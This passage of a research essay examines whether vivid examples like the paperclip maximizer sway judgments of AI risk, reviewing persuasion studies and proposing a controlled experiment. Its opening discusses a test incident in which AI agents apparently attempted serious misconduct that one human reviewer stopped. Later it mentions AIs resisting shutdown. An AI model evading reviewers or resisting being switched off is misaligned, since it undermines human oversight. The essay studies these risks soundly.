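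Mitchell and Hobbhahn disagree partly about a likelihood ratio. If Mitchell is right, such behavior was to be expected in this test even if developers will eventually give highly capable AIs the goals they intend. The incident might then be only 1.2 times as probable if developers will fail as it is if they will succeed. If Hobbhahn is right, it might be three times as probable. Someone who starts with a credence of 0.3 that developers will fail would raise it to 0.34 with a ratio of 1.2 and to 0.56 with a ratio of 3. For the woman who had reached 1.9% after reading about paperclips, the total would rise to 2.1% or 3.5%. These ratios are invented, but further tests, unlike further paperclip stories, could help settle which is closer.

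The incident is much weaker evidence about whether an AI could gain decisive power. The most serious attempts failed, and a single careful person stopped the worst of them. AISI warns that the margin was narrow in several cases and that a more capable agent might succeed, but getting past one reviewer would take far less capability than overcoming all human resistance.

To find out how common such behavior is in ordinary use, researchers would need to test the same models many more times, with their usual filters, clear limits and solvable tasks. If agents did something like this once in 1,000 ordinary runs, 122 runs would have only an 11% chance of including a case, and researchers would need about 3,000 runs without one to rule out a rate that high.

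## Whether vivid examples change judgments of AI risk

No published experiment seems to have tested whether the paperclip maximizer sways people more than a plain statement of its premises would. The same seems true of *AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues about how AI could develop within a few years. One academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that thought experiments make advanced AI "a very easy thing to talk about", but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

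Few tests of other messages about AI kept the facts roughly constant while varying something like vividness. Those that did mostly found little or no difference.

### Same facts, different presentation

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, came closest to comparing texts with the same content. They gave 718 people in the United States seven or eight pages of news and explanatory writing about either chatbots or recommendation systems. Half read a version that described the systems in human terms, and half read a plainer version. One passage in the first version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer version mentioned only "the mechanisms behind them".

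Before and after reading, people answered questions on topics such as who is responsible when AI causes harm and whether humans could lose control of it. Hou and colleagues compared the two versions using Bayes factors, each the ratio of how likely the data are if the wording matters to how likely they are if it doesn't. With both technologies combined, the Bayes factors favored no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including the one on losing control.

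Human-sounding language is only loosely related to vividness, though. Saying that a system "thinks" makes it no easier to picture than saying it has mechanisms, and neither version was meant to stir emotion. The experiment also had only about a 27% chance of finding a significant difference if the true d was 0.1.

Another 97 people read about the dangers of AI, including a comparison with nuclear weapons. Afterwards they had a less favorable view of AI's effect on society, and the evidence for that change was overwhelming. They also had less confidence in safety testing, but the questions about testing were different before and after, which may explain some of that change. The evidence on whether they became more worried about losing control was inconclusive.

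Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. Their results fit this, but the text about dangers differed from the others in topic, argument and tone, and was probably also more vivid.

In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Menon and Zhang (2025) varied closeness in time, which is part of Nisbett and Ross's definition of vividness. They surveyed 2,440 American adults, telling some that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, and others that it would arrive in 2030 or 2060. A fourth group got no date. According to UC Merced, where Menon works, people who read that the breakthroughs were imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read that they were distant.

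Someone who expects to work for another 20 years has much more reason to worry about a date of 2026 than one of 2060, so if people believed the dates, the nearer one should have alarmed them more even if vividness has no effect. Perhaps they did not believe the dates. Closeness in time had little influence here, but this survey was about jobs, and people may react differently to a threat to their lives.

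### One victim against many

The experiment that comes up most often in support of vivid messages about AI is from Ward, Noetel and colleagues (2024), *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. The researchers wrote short stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. The researchers gave each of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia one story at random.

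Concern rose after every kind of story. Afterward, it was 0.06 points higher for the stories with one victim than for the statistical ones (p = 0.016). If the two groups were about the same size, this corresponds to a d of at most about 0.11. That is close to the original pooled estimate for the identifiable victim effect on giving, which fell almost to zero once researchers corrected for publication bias.

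Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to vividness, because people rated the stories with one victim as more vivid and those ratings statistically accounted for about two thirds of the difference. They call this full mediation because the remaining third was not statistically significant. But the remainder could plausibly be anything from a small effect in the opposite direction to one at least as large as the whole difference.

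A more basic problem is that the researchers measured vividness rather than assigning it. Someone unsettled by a story about a nerve agent may call it vivid for that reason, in which case the concern came first. A fairer test would compare graphic and flat versions of the same victim's story.

They also contradict themselves in a figure caption, where they report that people found the stories with one victim *less* vivid. The caption numbers the two kinds of story differently from the analysis, so a labeling mistake is the most likely explanation, but anyone who relies on the result should check the data first. Ward did this work for an honours thesis, and the account is a forum post, so the result is best treated as early evidence.

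The post's practical advice goes well beyond the experiment. Ward and colleagues suggest replacing one of the standard AI risk examples, a request to copy a strawberry cell by cell, with the idea that AIs could earn enough money to run billions of copies of themselves. They think this is easier to imagine as a danger. But a strawberry is easier to picture than billions of AIs, which are more like the subjects of their statistical stories. They did not test either example, or any story in which AI escapes human control.

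### Stories and arguments about losing control

Two small experiments did use texts about AI escaping human control. Wilson, who promotes public outreach about AI risk, gave 100 Americans one of four readings and asked how it had affected their concern. The average response was 1.88 for a story about people gradually losing control of AI and 1.24 for an explanation of instrumental convergence. The differences between the four readings were not significant (p = 0.179), which is unsurprising with about 25 people per reading.

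It is also hard to tell which of those two texts was more vivid. The explanation mentioned King Midas, an AI that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing, and another that drove a boat in circles to collect points. The story had no characters, and much of it was about AIs taking over finance, planning and strategy. If the story really was more persuasive, that may be because it described step by step how things could go wrong. Wilson now runs workshops and has no plans for a larger study.

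In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, of whom 87 got past the reading stage. He randomly assigned them one of four texts. One was an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose as a vivid, emotional scenario set in the near future. The others were a summary of worries about AI by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning by Bill Joy mainly about other technologies, and a magazine article that didn't mention human extinction.

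Beliefs changed little after any of the texts, and the differences between them were not significant. Field takes this as a sign that experts have firm worldviews that resist persuasion. But with about 22 people per text, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the effect size (d) was almost 0.9. That is about five times the average effect of vividness on attitudes in Blondé and Girandola's meta-analysis after they excluded outliers.

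Some experts may have disliked the drama. One complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events" when asked what was implausible or problematic about the reading. People found Russell's text the most convincing, but he is a leading AI researcher who wrote a standard textbook, so his reputation may have persuaded them more than his style did.

A better experiment should copy Field's separate questions about beliefs such as whether future AIs will be tools without their own goals and whether people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. These beliefs are close to the premises of the paperclip argument, so the answers can show which step of an argument a text has affected.

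### An argument about music

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll of about 570 Americans, which its organizers call small and scrappy. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would lead to human extinction or leave humanity without power, read one of eleven texts, and then estimated it again. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. The average estimate rose by 1.3 percentage points.

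One of the eleven texts was a control. It was presented as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it only argued that AI might contribute a lot to music. People rated it the third most compelling. It ranked ninth at raising risk estimates, ahead of two real arguments. With about 45 people per text, the ranking is mostly noise, but the result suggests that a rise of about a point may have little to do with what people read.

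In the first round, each argument came with a list of counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only seven raised them. Estimates rose overall when AI Impacts removed the counterarguments. AI Impacts ran the two versions in separate rounds instead of randomly assigning people to them within one round, so something else may have changed as well. Still, the list of counterarguments may have affected estimates more than anything about the arguments themselves.

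The way people entered their answers also affected the results. They gave lower probabilities when they chose from buttons, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made small numbers seem normal. They changed their answers more often with a slider, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. One person called an argument fairly compelling and then went from 26% to 0%. Such variation makes it hard for an experiment on vividness to detect a shift of one or two points.

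### Headlines and a public talk

Larger changes in opinion come from studies that weren't designed to isolate vividness. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people. Some read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

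People who read the catastrophic headlines rated AI's capability to cause catastrophe higher than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the difference was 0.31 points, about half as large relative to the length of the scale, and it was not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

The same headlines also raised the rating for immediate harms by 0.18 points in the first experiment, so much of the effect may be a general increase in alarm about AI. Because the control group read nothing, the comparison can't show whether the effect came from the headlines' vividness, their claims, or the impression that a newspaper took the danger seriously. Hoes and Gilardi were testing whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and found no consistent sign that it does.

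Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Soares gave the talk, and Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9% among the 89 people who answered both times:

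| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Average change | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | +10 points | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 points | 22% | 3% |
| Expert | 10 | −4 points | 0% | 20% |

The change among the experts comes from only two people. There was no control group, so we can't tell how much of the rise in estimates came from answering twice or from wanting to be polite to the speaker. About half of the roughly 180 people in the room didn't complete both surveys. The survey asked about familiarity only after the event, when people who had just heard something surprising may have decided that they hadn't known much before.

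Estimates rose here despite counterarguments, unlike in the first round of the AI Impacts poll, possibly because Soares could answer them. A reader of AI Impacts' results proposed testing this by printing a reply under each counterargument.

### What people say would move them

Some campaigners think that talk of extinction is the wrong way to interest the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) give three reasons in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers unconnected to their own lives. On this view, scenarios such as *AI 2027* feel unrealistic however detailed they are, while people can easily imagine losing their job or seeing a child harmed.

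In one study, 1,063 Americans saw sets of four short messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. The 18 messages covered six topics. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about extinction did worst.

This is evidence about which messages people prefer, not about which ones change their beliefs or make them act. People can be wrong about what persuades them, as they were in the experiments by Collins and colleagues. The test also doesn't separate concreteness from topic. A parent may choose a message about children because she cares about children, and would choose it even if it were written abstractly.

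Comparing messages on the same topic would be more informative, and the comparisons Trippenbach and colleagues report don't favor vivid storytelling. The topic mattered more than the technique. Among messages about jobs and children, those that stated a risk did better than "emotionally vivid but detached storytelling". In one message about mental health, someone says an AI therapist made them doubt what was real. That message did so badly that it lowered the average for its topic.

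These results are compatible with those of Hoes and Gilardi, because a headline about extinction can make someone rate AI as more dangerous without making her want to sign a petition. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilize people, and recommend vivid stories of present harms regardless of how common those harms are. That may be good campaign advice, but someone estimating a risk who ignored how common the harm is would be making the mistake that Nisbett and Ross described.

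### Why a change in stated risk isn't enough

If a newcomer at the Harvard event goes from 50% to 62%, she has treated the event as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. Whether that is too much depends on what she learned. If she had never considered that an AI might have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, and she finds no flaw in the argument, 1.6 could be reasonable. If she learned only that Soares believes what he wrote in his book, the ratio should be about 1, because that was already clear from the book's title.

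Newcomers changed their estimates more than people who knew the arguments well. Sensible people would behave this way, since an argument that someone has already taken into account shouldn't move them again, but the same thing would happen if newcomers were easier to sway. The survey results fit both explanations. So does the increase in people's confidence, which Kestin and Soares see as a sign of genuine updating, because people who have been misled can also feel more confident.

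Lowering an estimate of the risk can be just as reasonable. Of AI Impacts' arguments, the least effective at raising estimates was that experts give human extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%". People in the poll had started at 24% on average. Someone who starts there and learns that experts say 5% has a good reason to lower her estimate, even though the argument was meant to raise it.

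Finding no change in the average judgment doesn't rule out excess influence either, because a vivid story could make one reader too worried and strike another as too silly to take seriously. An experiment therefore needs something to compare people's answers with. Researchers can't use the true probability of a future event, because nobody knows it, but they can write texts that they know shouldn't change certain beliefs.

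### The missing experiment

A good experiment would randomly assign people to four texts of the same length:

- **Abstract:** a highly capable AI could have a goal that people would find pointless, and would have reasons to gather resources and prevent people from stopping it.
- **Paperclips:** the same argument, sentence by sentence, about an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible.
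- **Dull example:** the same argument about an AI that wants to add as many entries as possible to an inventory database.
- **Irrelevant story:** a vivid account of a fire at an ordinary paperclip factory, with no AI in it.

The dull database example matters because the paperclip version gives people an example, and one that is easy to picture, while the abstract text gives them neither. If the paperclip and database versions both do better than the abstract one, people benefit from having any example. Only a difference between the paperclip and database versions would suggest that vividness matters.

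Including an irrelevant story lets researchers measure how much answers change when people learn nothing about AI. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows why this comparison is useful, in two experiments that weren't about AI risk. Some people used an AI system to help them write a story about their own lives after a cut in science funding or a cyberattack on satellites. Others read an expert's story on the same topic, or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

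In the experiment on science funding, the expert's story about a girl whose cancer was cured made the issue feel closer than the unrelated writing did, by about 0.44 standard deviations, but support for funding was slightly lower (by about 0.06). The personal stories made both issues feel closer still. Compared with unrelated writing, they clearly increased support for protecting satellites, by 0.67, but the increase for science funding was only 0.10 and not significant. Evidently a risk can feel closer without people changing their opinion of it, so the missing experiment should measure both how close the risk feels and what people think about it.

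After reading, everyone would give a probability for the whole outcome and for each premise of the paperclip argument, assuming the earlier premises are true. The first three texts should argue for the first two premises but only assume the other two, that developers fail to give the AI the intended goal and that it gains decisive power. No text would then give readers a reason to think it more likely that an AI could gain such power. If people who read about paperclips give that premise a higher probability than people who read about the fire, the difference is excess influence. If the database text has the same effect, vividness isn't the cause.

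Each person's answers can also be checked against each other. Suppose a man gives the four premises probabilities of 80%, 50%, 50% and 20%. Together they imply a 4% chance of this kind of disaster, but he says 15%. Many people will make mistakes like this after reading any text, because it is hard to multiply probabilities mentally. But if the gap is consistently wider after the paperclip version than after the database version, the vivid example has led people further from what their own beliefs imply.

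The researchers should ask again a week later, since stories lose their influence more slowly than statistics. These invented averages, for the belief that a capable AI could have almost any goal, show why both dates matter. People who read about the fire stay at 50% throughout:

| Text | Any example persuades | Vividness persuades at once | Vividness only slows forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 60%, then 54% | 60%, then 54% | 60%, then 54% |
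| Dull example | 65%, then 57% | 60%, then 54% | 60%, then 54% |
| Paperclips | 65%, then 57% | 65%, then 57% | 60%, then 57% |

Researchers would need to measure judgments on the first day to distinguish the last two columns, and again after a week to detect the effect in the last column.

Detecting a d of 0.17 between two groups with 80% power takes about 540 people in each, or about 2,160 for all four. If a fifth of them don't come back after a week, the researchers need to start with about 2,700. Asking for the same probabilities before the reading could cut these numbers roughly in half if people's first and second answers correlate at 0.7. But people may repeat their first answer to seem consistent, as many of the 65% in AI Impacts' poll may have done. A compromise would be to ask only a random half of them beforehand.

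One vivid example and one dull example wouldn't be enough for a conclusion about vividness in general, because other things about the paperclip example could affect the results. Some readers have heard it before, and others find it absurd. The researchers could add a second vivid example, an AI that covers the planet in smiling faces, and pair it with another dull goal. They should also ask people how familiar they are with the arguments before they read anything, since Ashkinaze and colleagues, like Kestin and Soares, found the largest changes among people who knew least about the topic.

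Asking for probabilities may itself make people think about AI more. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tracks public awareness of the issue, avoids this with an open question that asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. Putting this question first in the follow-up would show whether AI comes to mind more readily after the vivid version. If it does, but the probabilities people give are the same in every group, the paperclip example has made the risk more available without making it seem more likely.

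A test of *AI 2027* would need a different comparison, because a long scenario includes many claims that a short argument leaves out. One group could read a section of the story, and another could read a plain list of the same events with the same dates. Both groups would then estimate how likely the final outcome is by any route, and how likely the whole sequence is to happen as described. The researchers could compare how many people in each group commit the conjunction fallacy by rating the whole sequence as more likely than the final outcome.
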